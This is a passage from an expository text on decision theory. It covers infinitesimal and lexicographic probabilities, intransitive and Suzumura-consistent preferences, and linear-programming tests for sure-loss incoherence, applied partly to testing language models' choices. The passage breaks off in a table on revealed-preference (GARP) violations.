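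If a pointer can stop anywhere on a dial, the points can't all have positive probability, even if their probabilities are unequal. For any whole number n, fewer than n points can have a probability above 1/n, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so we could number all the points with positive probability by listing those above 1/2, then those above 1/3, and so on. But a dial has uncountably many points, so no such list can include them all. Under any ordinary probability, almost every point therefore has probability zero, and a ticket on it is worth exactly as much as no ticket.

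### How infinitesimals help

Infinitesimal chances, like the coin's chance of landing on its edge, can also break ties, as a simpler ordering on two states shows. A chooser ranks gambles by their total payoff on heads and tails, and breaks ties in favour of the gamble that pays more on heads. She prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the totals are equal and the first pays more on heads. But she prefers (0, 1.01) to (1, 0), and would do so for any payoff on tails above 1.

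No ordinary probability represents this ordering. If heads has probability 1/2, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same value. If heads has probability 0.51, then (1, 0) correctly ranks above (0, 1), but it also wrongly ranks above (0, 1.01), because it is worth 0.51 and (0, 1.01) is worth only about 0.495. A smaller ordinary advantage for heads leads to the same mistake when the tails payoff is closer to 1. We therefore let heads have probability 1/2 + ε and tails 1/2 − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, smaller than any positive ordinary number.

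| Gamble | Total payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0.505 − 1.01ε |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 + ε |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 − ε |

The ordinary part of the value compares the totals, and the infinitesimal part breaks ties.

We can give every point on the dial probability ε. If the whole dial has length one, an arc that includes one of its endpoints has a probability equal to its length. We add ε if it includes both endpoints and subtract ε if it includes neither. The quarter from 12 o'clock to 3 o'clock then has probability 1/4 + ε if it includes both endpoints and 1/4 if it leaves out only 3 o'clock. Every ticket on a point is now worth something. We can also update on events that used to have probability zero. If we learn that the pointer stopped exactly at 12 o'clock or 3 o'clock, each has probability ε/(2ε) = 1/2.

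We can do this without disturbing the original probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. Hofweber and Schindler (2016), in *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure*, proved that every ordinary probability has such an approximation, which gives a positive value to every non-empty set of states. (The hyperreals are a number system that adds infinitesimals and infinite numbers to the ordinary ones.)

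Even so, infinitesimals don't preserve every judgment we might want to make. In 2007, the philosopher Timothy Williamson asked how likely it is that a fair coin, tossed forever, always lands heads. This should be half as likely as heads on every toss from the second onwards. But the second event is also an endless run of heads, starting one toss later, so it seems the two should be equally likely. Both judgments can hold only if the probability is zero, because no other number, infinitesimal or ordinary, equals half of itself.

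Someone who respects weak dominance has to deny that getting heads on every toss is as likely as getting heads on every toss after the first. A bet on the second event pays whenever a bet on the first does, and it also pays if only the first toss is tails, so it weakly dominates the other bet. This is a real problem for anyone who thinks that the starting time cannot matter, though it arises only with infinitely many tosses.

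### Why a list of probabilities is not always enough

A lexicographic list of probabilities is a similar method that uses only ordinary numbers. The chooser puts several probabilities in order of priority, compares two gambles by their expected values under the first, and moves to the next only to break a tie. For the two-state ordering, the first probability gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second gives heads 1. Halpern describes the same ordering and shows that on finitely many states, lists and infinitesimal probabilities represent exactly the same preferences. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities can represent every ordering that a list can, and some that no list can.

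The reason is that a list must have a first entry. Suppose the states are numbered, and the chooser thinks each state is infinitely more likely than the one before. She prefers a bet on state 2 to any multiple of the same bet on state 1, a bet on state 3 to any multiple of the same bet on state 2, and so on. She also prefers a bet on state 1 to nothing. These preferences are coherent, because any finite set of them fits an ordinary probability in which each state is sufficiently more likely than the one before.

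If a list represented her preferences, some probability in it, say the fifth, would be the first to give state 1 a positive chance. State 2 must get a positive chance earlier, since otherwise a large enough bet on state 1 would be at least as good as the bet on state 2. State 3 must get one earlier still, and so on. But there are infinitely many states to place and only four positions before the fifth. Allowing the list to be infinitely long doesn't help, because moving repeatedly towards the front of such a list always ends after finitely many steps.

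Infinitesimals have no such limit. We can give state 1 the probability ε, state 2 the square root of ε, state 3 the cube root, and so on. Each probability is infinitely larger than the one before but still infinitesimal. Finite additivity allows the rest of the probability to belong to infinite sets of states.

### What the choice means for a test

As with the coin that might land on its edge, representing the two-state ordering requires infinitesimals only if the record is infinite. If the smallest tails payoff above 1 that a tester compared with (1, 0) was 1.01, she can represent the two-state chooser's answers by giving heads an ordinary probability of 0.501. That makes (1, 0) worth 0.501, which is between 0.499 for (0, 1) and about 0.504 for (0, 1.01).

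When a record contains finitely many comparisons over finitely many states, it meets de Finetti's grade if and only if some ordinary probability fits every comparison. To respect weak dominance as well, the probability only has to give every state a positive chance.

Respecting weak dominance can matter even if the tester never directly compares a gamble with one that dominates it. Suppose a race has three horses, A, B and C, and every bet pays 1 if it wins. The chooser is indifferent between a bet on "A or C" and a bet on B, and between a bet on B and a bet on A. If she makes both swaps, she trades a bet on "A or C" for a bet on A alone, which leaves her worse off if C wins and no better off otherwise. Her answers fit probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and zero for C, so she meets de Finetti's grade. She fails the stricter grade because no assignment that gives C a positive probability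 fits both answers.

When every recorded comparison is strict, all three grades give the same result. If an ordinary probability fits finitely many strict preferences, each preferred gamble has a higher expected value by some positive margin. We can therefore move a little probability to the states that have none without reversing any preference. A tester who counts each forced choice as a strict preference will reach the same verdict under every grade.

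## Which intransitive patterns are incoherent?

Preferences can fail to be transitive because they contain a cycle with a strict link, which always violates the coherence criterion, or because a comparison is missing, which usually does not. The table lists the main patterns for three options, where "A over B" means that the chooser strictly prefers A to B.

| Preferences | Transitive? | Coherent? |
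|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A and C not compared | No | Usually |
| A indifferent to B, B indifferent to C, A and C not compared | No | Usually |
| Indifference between every two options | Yes | Usually |
| A over C, B incomparable to both | Yes | Usually |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | No | Never |
| A indifferent to B, B indifferent to C, A over C | No | Never |

"Usually" means that the pattern is coherent unless the payoffs of the options, or some further comparison, create a conflict.

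### When a comparison is missing

Suppose a chooser strictly prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view on how A compares with C. If she makes each exchange once, she gives up B and C and receives A and B, which amounts to trading C for A. This trade is harmless unless C pays at least as much as A in every state.

A committee can easily end up with such preferences. Bossert and Suzumura's *Quasi-transitive and Suzumura consistent relations* (2011) gives the example of a four-person committee that ranks one option above another if nobody objects, or if three members are in favour and one is against. Two members rank the options A, B, C, another ranks them C, A, B, and the last ranks them B, C, A. The committee prefers A to B and B to C, each by three to one, but it splits two against two on A and C and so leaves them unranked.

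With three options, this rule never leads to a cycle. Each of the four members has a transitive ranking, so each must object to at least one of the three preferences in a cycle. That makes at least four objections, but the rule allows at most one per preference, or three in total. With four options, a cycle can contain four preferences, which allows four objections. Such a cycle occurs if the members rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

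Depending on the payoffs, a chooser's preferences can lead her to a sure loss even when one comparison is missing. Suppose she prefers (1, 1) to (0, 3) and (0, 3) to (2, 2), where each pair gives the payoffs for heads and tails. She has never compared (1, 1) with (2, 2), but if she starts with (2, 2), trades it for (0, 3), and trades that for (1, 1), she loses one unit whichever way the coin lands.

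The conflict can also be harder to see. Suppose she prefers (3, 0) to (1, 3) and (1, 3) to (2, 2). Neither (3, 0) nor (2, 2) dominates the other. But if she trades (1, 3) for (3, 0) once and (2, 2) for (1, 3) twice, she gives up (5, 7) in total and receives (5, 6). No probability of heads makes sense of both preferences, because the first requires it to be above 3/5 and the second requires it to be below 1/2.

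Chains of indifference are even less prone to incoherence, because without a strict preference only a dominated total can make the record incoherent. If the chooser is indifferent between every two of three options, her preferences are transitive. With four options, she could be indifferent between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, without comparing A with C or B with D. These preferences are intransitive, but trading all the way around only gives her back the option she started with. They become incoherent if she also strictly prefers A to C, because she could then trade C for A, A for B and B for C, and end up back at C despite strictly preferring the first trade.

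Recorded preferences can also fail transitivity trivially. If someone is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires her to weakly prefer A to itself, but a tester may never have recorded that preference. Pedersen's *Comparative Expectations* (2014) does not require it for coherence.

The remaining harmless pattern is a strict preference for A over C, with B incomparable to both. Suppose C is a teaching job, A is the same job with moving costs paid, and B is a job on a fishing boat. The chooser prefers A to C but cannot rank B against either. This looks intransitive only if we mistake incomparability for indifference. The only exchange she has agreed to is C for A, which improves her position. Her preferences would be incoherent if she were instead indifferent between B and each version of the teaching job, because she would then trade A for B and B for C, and lose the payment for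 her moving costs.

### When the preferences form a cycle

A preference cycle with at least one strict preference is incoherent because a chooser who goes round it once gets back every option they gave up. This holds whatever the cycle's length or payoffs.

Someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but strictly prefers A to C, can trade C for A, A for B and B for C. She strictly prefers what she gets only in the first trade, but one such trade is enough to make the pattern incoherent. The coffee drinker who strictly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest is incoherent for the same reason, though the cycle takes a thousand exchanges instead of three.

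A simple rule for comparing gambles can produce a cycle of strict preferences. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, describe a chooser who prefers one gamble to another if the states where it does better are more probable than the states where it does worse. With three equally likely states, the chooser prefers the gamble that does better in two of them. The payoffs below are chosen to fit their example.

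| She receives | She gives up | States where she gains |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | 2 and 3 |
| Total: (6, 6, 6) | Total: (6, 6, 6) | None |

In each exchange, she gains one unit in two of the three states and loses two units in the other. The rule ignores the size of these gains and losses. All three exchanges together change nothing.

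The states can also be features of the options. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, suggest that a house buyer's preferences could form a cycle if the buyer compares houses on cost, space and location and prefers whichever is better on more of them.

The pattern with two indifferences also has a natural source. *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity* (Koida, 2021) notes that, according to much of the literature, intransitive indifference should be more common when options have conflicting advantages than when one dominates the other. Another of Fargier and Perny's rules shows why. If all states are equally plausible, someone who follows it will strictly prefer a gamble only if it is better in some state and worse in none, and will otherwise be indifferent.

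Under this rule, she is indifferent between (2, 2) and (0, 3), and between (0, 3) and (1, 1), because each gamble in a pair does better in one state. She therefore trades (2, 2) for (0, 3) and then (0, 3) for (1, 1), and loses a unit in each state. If she instead treated such pairs as incomparable, she would refuse both trades, and her preference for (2, 2) over (1, 1) would be coherent.

### Transitive preferences can be incoherent

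A chooser strictly prefers (1, 1) to (3, 0) and to (0, 3). Her preferences contain no cycle, and they are transitive because she prefers neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) to any other gamble.

| Her judgment | She gives up | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers (1, 1) to (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Prefers (1, 1) to (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Total | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

She loses one unit whichever way the coin lands. Each preference is reasonable on its own if she thinks the side that pays 3 is unlikely, but heads and tails cannot both be unlikely. If heads has probability p, the two bets have expected values of 3p and 3(1 − p), which add up to 3, so at least one bet is worth 1.5 or more. A certain payoff must therefore exceed 1.5 to be better than both. Someone who dislikes risk might defend both choices, but she would have to deny that the payoffs are on a linear scale of utility.

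If she also prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3), her preferences become complete and transitive, with (1, 1) at the top, but she still suffers the same loss.

Even a ranking that respects the addition of events can be incoherent. Regoli reports that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, whose ranking on six states fits no probability, also found an example with five. We can build one by giving five states, a to e, the scores 3.9, 0.9, 2.9, 2 and 6. Every bet pays 1 if one of its states occurs. The chooser ranks all 32 possible bets by total score, except that she puts "a, b or c", which scores 7.7, above "d or e", which scores 8.

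The exception leaves the ranking transitive, since no other bet scores between 7.7 and 8. It also doesn't conflict with addition, because the two bets together cover all five states, so no state is left to add to both. But four of her preferences conflict.

| She receives a bet on | She gives up a bet on |
|---|---|
| a | b or c |
| c or d | a or b |
| b or e | a or c |
| a, b or c | d or e |

On each side, a, b and c appear twice and d and e once, so she ends up with exactly what she gave up. The ranking has no cycles, so a tester looking for them would miss the fault. No assignment of probabilities fits the ranking unless it turns all four strict preferences into ties, as 4/16, 1/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 6/16 do.

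### Options with no known payoffs

Researchers usually ask language models about options such as the athlete, the executive and the old woman, which have no stated payoff in any state. To apply the criterion, we need to represent each option as a gamble without assuming anything about how the options are related. We can invent one state for each option and let the option pay 1 in that state and 0 in the others.

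| Option | Gamble |
|---|---|
| Athlete | (1, 0, 0) |
| Executive | (0, 1, 0) |
| Old woman | (0, 0, 1) |

The states are included only to ensure that no option dominates another and that no combination of options can substitute for a different one.

With this representation, the chooser never suffers an outright loss. In each exchange she gives up one unit and receives one unit, so her total payoff across all states stays the same. If she gives up at least as much as she receives in every state, she must therefore receive exactly what she gives up in each one. Her preferences are incoherent only if they include a strict preference among exchanges that together return everything she gave up.

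A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options does not have this fault. Suppose the chooser ranks the athlete first, the executive second and the old woman third. We can give their states probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each option's expected value is the probability of its own state, so every exchange she wants raises her expected value, and the ranking is coherent. The same method works for any such ranking if we give tied options equal probabilities.

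Pedersen and Alexander prove that this holds for any number of options. With infinitely many options, the probabilities may have to include infinitesimals, because a ranking can have more levels than there are real numbers.

Incomplete or intransitive preferences are coherent if we can extend them to a complete and transitive ranking without losing a strict preference, because every complete and transitive ranking is coherent. Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition for such an extension to exist.

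### Suzumura consistency

Preferences are Suzumura consistent if they contain no cycle in which at least one preference is strict. Suzumura introduced this condition in *Remarks on the Theory of Collective Choice* (1976) and showed that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they satisfy it. Edward Szpilrajn had shown in 1930 that transitivity is enough for such an extension, but Suzumura's condition is weaker than transitivity.

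One direction is easy. Any extension would keep a cycle with a strict link, and a transitive ranking cannot contain one.

For the other direction, Bossert and Suzumura's 2009 proof has two steps. They first add every comparison that follows from a chain. If the chooser weakly prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, they add weak preferences for A over C, A over D and B over D. This cannot turn a strict preference into indifference. If she strictly prefers A to B, they would add a weak preference for B over A only if a chain led from B back to A, and that chain would complete a cycle with a strict link, which Suzumura consistency rules out. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) states that adding the implied comparisons keeps every strict preference strict if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

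The preferences are now transitive but may still leave some pairs of options unranked. To rank such a pair, we place one option above the other, then place everything at least as good as the higher option above everything no better than the lower one. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and juice to water, and has made no other comparison. If we place coffee above juice, we must also place tea above juice, and both tea and coffee above water. Ranking pairs this way never reverses a strict preference, and Zorn's lemma extends the argument to infinitely many options, as in Pedersen and Alexander's extension theorem.

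So for options with no known payoffs, preferences are coherent exactly when they contain no cycle with a strict link. GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman are incoherent if we treat each as a strict preference. Without the choice between the old woman and the athlete, the other two would be coherent.

Suzumura's condition is also useful when the probabilities of the payoffs are given. *Expected utility without full transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2014) uses it in place of transitivity in the axioms of expected utility. Completeness then no longer follows from the axioms, so the theory allows a wider range of preferences.

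### How it compares with other weakenings of transitivity

Economists have weakened transitivity in other ways. Quasi-transitivity, which Amartya Sen named, requires only strict preferences to be transitive, so someone who strictly prefers A to B and B to C must strictly prefer A to C. Acyclicity is weaker still and forbids only cycles in which every preference is strict.

| Preferences | Transitive | Suzumura consistent | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic |
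|---|---|---|---|---|
| A indifferent to B, B indifferent to C, A and C not compared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A over B, B over C, A and C not compared | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A indifferent to B, B indifferent to C, A over C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A over B, B over C, A indifferent to C | No | No | No | Yes |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | No | No | No | No |

Transitive preferences satisfy all the other conditions, and Suzumura-consistent or quasi-transitive preferences are always acyclic. But neither Suzumura consistency nor quasi-transitivity implies the other.

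Quasi-transitivity is therefore a poor test of coherence for options with no known payoffs. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has not compared A with C fails it, although these preferences cannot harm her. It also passes the coffee drinker, who is incoherent. Acyclicity does not fail coherent people, but it passes more incoherent ones, including someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C.

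The choice of condition doesn't matter in the usual forced-choice test, because every intransitive set of answers contains a cycle of strict preferences and fails all four conditions. If the model can express indifference but must still compare every pair, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity, while quasi-transitivity is weaker.

When some comparisons are missing, checking only groups of three options can miss incoherent preferences. Bossert and Suzumura's 2011 paper considers a version of their condition that forbids only cycles of three. This guarantees transitivity when every pair has been compared. But suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and hasn't compared A with C or B with D. Her preferences are incoherent because they form a cycle of four, even though they contain no cycle of three.

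The conditions also differ in how we can repair a cycle by adding comparisons without removing any. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make her preferences Suzumura consistent, we have to make her indifferent between all three. For acyclicity, we only have to turn one of the strict preferences into indifference, and for quasi-transitivity two, but in both cases we have to choose which. Bossert and Suzumura prove that there is always a unique smallest repair for Suzumura consistency. A tester may not want that repair, though, because in this example it removes all the information about the person's strict preferences.

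### Why known payoffs make a test stronger

When a tester knows nothing about the options, only a cycle can show that a chooser is incoherent. If the tester knows the payoffs, two strict preferences are enough to show it, such as preferring the gamble (1, 1) to (3, 0) and to (0, 3). If the same gambles were described only as "box 1", "box 2" and "box 3", the tester would have no reason to object to either preference.

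We can measure the difference by counting how many of the eight possible sets of forced choices among three options are coherent. That number depends on what the tester knows about the options.

| What the tester knows about the options | Coherent sets of answers, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| They are (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 4 |
| One is an improved version of another | 3 |
| They are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) | 1 |

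For the options (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), the two cycles and the two rankings that put (1, 1) first are incoherent. A model that answered at random would therefore fail half the time. If the tester knew nothing about the options, only the cycles would count as incoherent, and the model would fail a quarter of the time.

We learn little when a model passes the last test in the table, because almost any model that can read numbers will prefer 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The gambles (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) make a more informative test because none of them dominates another. Each answer is defensible on its own, so a model can fail only if its answers conflict with one another.

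A tester can gain some of this power without knowing any payoffs, by using an option and an improved version of it. Suppose a chooser prefers a week in Rome to a bicycle, and prefers the bicycle to the same week in Rome with a free dinner. If the tester knows that she would value the dinner, these two answers are enough to show incoherence, because she would swap the holiday with the dinner for the bicycle, and the bicycle for the holiday without the dinner. Without knowing that, the tester has only a chain that lacks a comparison between the two holidays.

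Adding the same improvement to two different options requires a stronger assumption. Suppose someone prefers a kettle to a teacup, but prefers a teacup with a saucer to a kettle with a saucer. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up with the same items she started with. Her preferences would be incoherent if the saucer added the same value to both options, but a saucer is more useful with a teacup than with a kettle, so they are sensible. Here the tester would have to know that the saucer adds the same value to either option, whereas in the holiday example the tester only had to know that the dinner made the holiday better.

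The incoherence of a cycle with a strict link does not depend on assumptions of this kind. Whatever the options' payoffs, the chooser gives up and receives the same total, and she never has to hold two options at once because she can make the exchanges one after another. But a record that passes when the tester knows nothing about the options may still fail once the tester learns their payoffs.

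## How is a finite set of answers checked?

A tester with hundreds of recorded answers cannot try every combination of exchanges by hand. If she knows nothing about the options' payoffs, she only has to look for a cycle with a strict link, which she can do by drawing arrows between the options. If she knows the payoffs, she also has to search for multipliers, which she can do with linear programming.

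### Options with no known payoffs

To check the answers, we draw an arrow from A to B whenever the chooser weakly prefers A to B. Indifference gives an arrow in each direction, and an arrow is strict if no arrow runs in the opposite direction. We then group the options, putting two together if we can follow arrows from each to the other. The answers are incoherent exactly when a strict arrow joins two options in the same group.

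Suppose a traveller has compared five cities.

| Her judgment | Arrows | Within a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers Athens to Bergen | Athens → Bergen | No |
| Indifferent between Bergen and Cairo | Bergen ⇄ Cairo | Yes |
| Prefers Cairo to Dublin | Cairo → Dublin | Yes |
| Prefers Dublin to Bergen | Dublin → Bergen | Yes |
| Prefers Dublin to Essen | Dublin → Essen | No |

Bergen, Cairo and Dublin form a group, while Athens and Essen are each on their own. The arrow from Cairo to Dublin is strict, and other arrows lead from Dublin back to Cairo, so they form a cycle with a strict link. We can also use the groups to find the fault. Her judgments about Athens and Essen aren't part of the cycle, because no arrows lead back to Athens or out of Essen.

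If no strict arrow falls within a group, we can build a ranking that fits every answer by treating the options in each group as tied and placing each group above the groups its arrows lead to. The procedure ends with either a cycle or a ranking, and anyone can check either one against the answers. Standard algorithms find the groups by visiting each option and arrow only a few times, so checking all 1,225 pairs of 50 items takes a fraction of a second.

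A complete set of forced choices is transitive exactly when no two options have the same number of wins, so counting each option's wins is enough to check it. If four options all have different counts, those counts must be 3, 2, 1 and 0. The option with three wins beats all the others, the option with two wins beats the remaining two, and so on.

### Gambles with known payoffs

With gambles, the tester looks for multipliers that meet the criterion's conditions for incoherence. Each exchange of gᵢ for fᵢ gets a multiplier cᵢ, which is zero if the tester leaves that comparison out. The conditions are that the chooser gains in no state, and that either she loses in some state or at least one strict comparison has a positive multiplier.

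A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to linear inequalities. Here the program can maximise the sum of the multipliers on strict comparisons plus the chooser's total losses across all states. Because she gains in no state, neither part can be negative, so the maximum is zero if her answers are coherent and positive if they are not. We cap each multiplier at 1 because otherwise doubling a faulty combination would double the sum, and there would be no maximum.

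If the answers are incoherent, the program returns the multipliers that show it. The tester should check these multipliers in exact fractions, because some faulty combinations give back exactly what the chooser gave up, and a small rounding error could hide the match.

### Why a coherent record fits a probability

With finitely many states, a finite set of answers is coherent exactly when we can find a positive probability for every state such that the expected values of the gambles match every comparison. A weakly preferred gamble must have at least as high an expected value as the alternative, and a strictly preferred gamble must have a higher one.

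One direction uses expected values, as before. Under such a probability, no combination of her exchanges lowers her expected value, and any that includes a strict preference raises it. Every state has a positive chance, so a faulty combination would break one of these rules.

For the other direction, let dᵢ(s) be her gain in state s from exchange i, so that dᵢ(s) = fᵢ(s) − gᵢ(s). Let tᵢ be 1 if comparison i is strict and 0 otherwise. Without the cap on the multipliers, the program is to maximise

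Σᵢ cᵢ [tᵢ − Σₛ dᵢ(s)]

subject to cᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison and Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ(s) ≤ 0 in every state. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with one unknown for each constraint. In this case the dual has a non-negative number qₛ for each state, and for every comparison it requires

Σₛ qₛ dᵢ(s) ≥ tᵢ − Σₛ dᵢ(s).

If we move the last term to the left and write wₛ for 1 + qₛ, this becomes

Σₛ wₛ dᵢ(s) ≥ tᵢ, with every wₛ at least 1.

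The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that these weights exist exactly when the original program has a finite maximum. The maximum is finite only when it is zero, which means the answers are coherent. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into positive probabilities. Regoli gives the corresponding result for probabilities that can be zero in some states, which suits de Finetti's less strict grade of coherence.

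### A worked example

Suppose a chooser strictly prefers (1, 1) to (3, 0), and (5, 0) to (0, 4), where the payoffs are for heads and tails.

| Her judgment | Gain from one exchange | Required probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers (1, 1) to (3, 0) | (−2, 1) | Below 1/3 |
| Prefers (5, 0) to (0, 4) | (5, −4) | Above 4/9 |

No probability is both below 1/3 and above 4/9, so a faulty combination must exist. Making each exchange once is not faulty, because she gains 3 on heads and loses 3 on tails. If she makes the first exchange three times and the second once, she receives (8, 3) and gives up (9, 4), so she loses one unit whichever way the coin lands. Any ratio of first to second exchanges between 2.5 and 4 would also leave her no better off on heads or tails.

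If the second preference were for (5, 0) over (0, 2), it would only require the probability of heads to be above 2/7. The dual then has a solution, with weights of 3 for heads and 7 for tails, which make heads 30% likely. Both preferences are then for the option with the higher expected value, since (3, 0) is worth 0.9, less than the certain 1, and (5, 0) is worth 1.5, more than the 1.4 for (0, 2).

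### Scott's theorem

The same method settles a question de Finetti raised about comparisons of how likely events are. According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), de Finetti returned to such comparisons in 1949, after the mathematician George Pólya argued that numbers should have little role in modelling belief. De Finetti treated each comparison as a linear inequality between probabilities and conjectured that, for finitely many events, his axioms guarantee a probability that agrees with the ranking, even without the equally likely events he had assumed in 1931.

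Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's counterexamples showed that he was wrong. The five-state ranking that put "a, b or c" above "d or e" fails for the same reason as theirs. Each state appears equally often on both sides of its four conflicting comparisons, so if we add up the inequalities, the total would have to be greater than itself.

Scott's theorem shows that this is the only way such a ranking can fail. Some probability agrees with the ranking unless a finite list of its comparisons, with repeats allowed and at least one comparison strict, contains every state equally often on both sides.

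This is a simpler form of the test for gambles. Since each bet pays 0 or 1, the linear program contains only whole numbers, so if it has a solution, it has one in fractions. Multiplying that solution by a common denominator gives the whole number of times to repeat each comparison. If the chooser gives up more than she receives in some state, we can balance the list by adding comparisons in which she weakly prefers a bet on that state to nothing.

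Scott gave no reason why a rational person should care how often each state appears. Snow gives one by treating each comparison as a choice between two bets that pay $1. In the five-state example, the bets the chooser accepts pay $2 in total if a, b or c occurs and $1 if d or e occurs, and so do the bets she rejects. She has therefore judged one set of bets strictly better than another that always pays the same. Snow acknowledges that this is less dramatic than a sure loss.

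### What the answers imply about new pairs

Suppose a tester has recorded only that the chooser strictly prefers (3, 0) to (1, 1). Heads must then have a probability above 1/3, which makes (4, 0) worth more than 4/3. To remain coherent, the chooser must therefore also prefer (4, 0) to (1, 1) if asked. But heads might still be more or less likely than tails, so (2, 0) might be worth more or less than 1, and she could coherently prefer either (2, 0) or (1, 1).

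We can also find the implied preference without using probabilities. Exchanging (1, 1) for (4, 0) gains her (3, −1), which is the (2, −1) she already wanted plus a free (1, 0). Regoli reports that a consistent record implies a new weak preference exactly when its gain is the sum of non-negative multiples of recorded gains and a gamble that never loses. The new preference is strict if the sum uses a gain from a strict comparison. It is also strict if the added gamble could pay something and every state has a positive chance.

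For larger records, the tester can use a linear program to find the lowest and highest expected gain from the new exchange across all probabilities that fit the answers so far. For (4, 0) against (1, 1), the expected gain ranges from 1/3 to 3, so it is always positive. For (2, 0) against (1, 1), it ranges from −1/3 to 1, so it could be negative, zero or positive.

Knowing whether earlier answers already imply a preference between two options helps a tester decide what to ask next. If they do, asking about that pair tests the chooser's coherence. If the pair is still open, either preference is coherent, so her answer cannot reveal incoherence immediately, but it narrows the range of probabilities and may settle other comparisons. By the extension theorem, a chooser who has been coherent so far always has at least one answer that keeps her coherent.

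### How serious is a failure?

A set of answers fails the check whether it contains one inconsistency or many. Some failures may be only sampling error, so a tester will often want a measure of severity as well as a pass-or-fail result.

One measure of incoherence is the smallest number of answers we must delete to make the rest coherent. Another, for a complete set of forced choices, is the share of triples that form cycles. We can calculate this share from each option's number of wins. In every transitive triple, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding up these counts for all options gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cycles.

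These measures can rate the same record differently. Suppose a model's answers follow a single ranking of ten options, except that it chooses the last over the first. Deleting that one answer out of 45 makes the record coherent. But the answer forms a cycle with each of the eight options in between, so eight of the 120 triples are cyclic. If the model had reversed two neighbouring options instead, there would be no cycles. The share of cyclic triples gives more weight to errors between options that are far apart in the ranking. Deletion counts each error once, but the smallest deletion can be very hard to compute in large records with many overlapping cycles.

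For choices with payoffs, we can measure how much the chooser is certain to lose. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures that divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, because an opponent can double any sure loss by doubling the stakes. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews gives a linear program that finds the largest guaranteed loss per unit of total stake. The bookmaker who priced a bet on an event at 0.4 and a bet against it at 0.7 loses 0.1 on two one-unit bets, or 0.05 per unit.

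The same number measures how far her prices are from being coherent. Lowering each by 0.05 makes them add up to 1, and changing both by less would not be enough. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) notes that this equivalence between guaranteed loss and distance from coherence was already known, citing work including a 2002 paper by Schervish and his colleagues.

We can apply the same idea to comparisons. In the worked example, the chooser loses one unit over four exchanges, or 0.25 per exchange, and no other mix of the exchanges guarantees her opponent a larger gain per exchange. The probability of heads that comes closest to fitting her answers is 5/12. At that probability, (3, 0) is worth 0.25 more than (1, 1), and (0, 4) is worth 0.25 more than (5, 0), so the values contradict each of her preferences by 0.25, which equals her guaranteed loss per exchange. Multiplying all the payoffs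 by ten would make the loss ten times as large, so a tester should put the payoffs on the same scale before comparing results.

Guaranteed loss cannot be used to grade every failure. Someone who trades around a cycle of strict preferences ends up with what she started with and loses nothing, so she scores zero no matter how many cycles her answers contain. For options without payoffs, the tester has to count deletions or cyclic triples instead.

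*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used guaranteed profit to grade models' probability forecasts. Each model answered 14 related questions per stock-day, meaning one stock on one day. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the total stake over 100 stock-days. The profit was at least 0.1% on 48 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%. These inconsistencies between stated probabilities are small, but we can't infer from them how often the model would choose incoherently between pairs.

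### Choices from budgets

Economists have a similar test for shopping, which infers preferences from purchases instead of asking about pairs. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a weak preference for the one she bought. If the other basket would have cost less than she spent, the preference is strict, because she could have bought that basket and had money left over. This assumes that she always wants something more.

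The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one, so it has the same form as Suzumura consistency. Under GARP, a preference is strict when choosing the other option would have left money over, whereas in a record of pairs it is strict when the reverse preference is missing.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who proposed a simpler axiom in 1938, and to Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it to chains of choices in 1950. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies what we now call GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all the choices. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) credits Erwin Diewert with turning Afriat's condition into a linear program in 1973, and Hal Varian with showing in 1982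 that the condition is equivalent to GARP.

A shopper who buys more of whichever fruit is dearer can violate GARP in two weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Apples and pears bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
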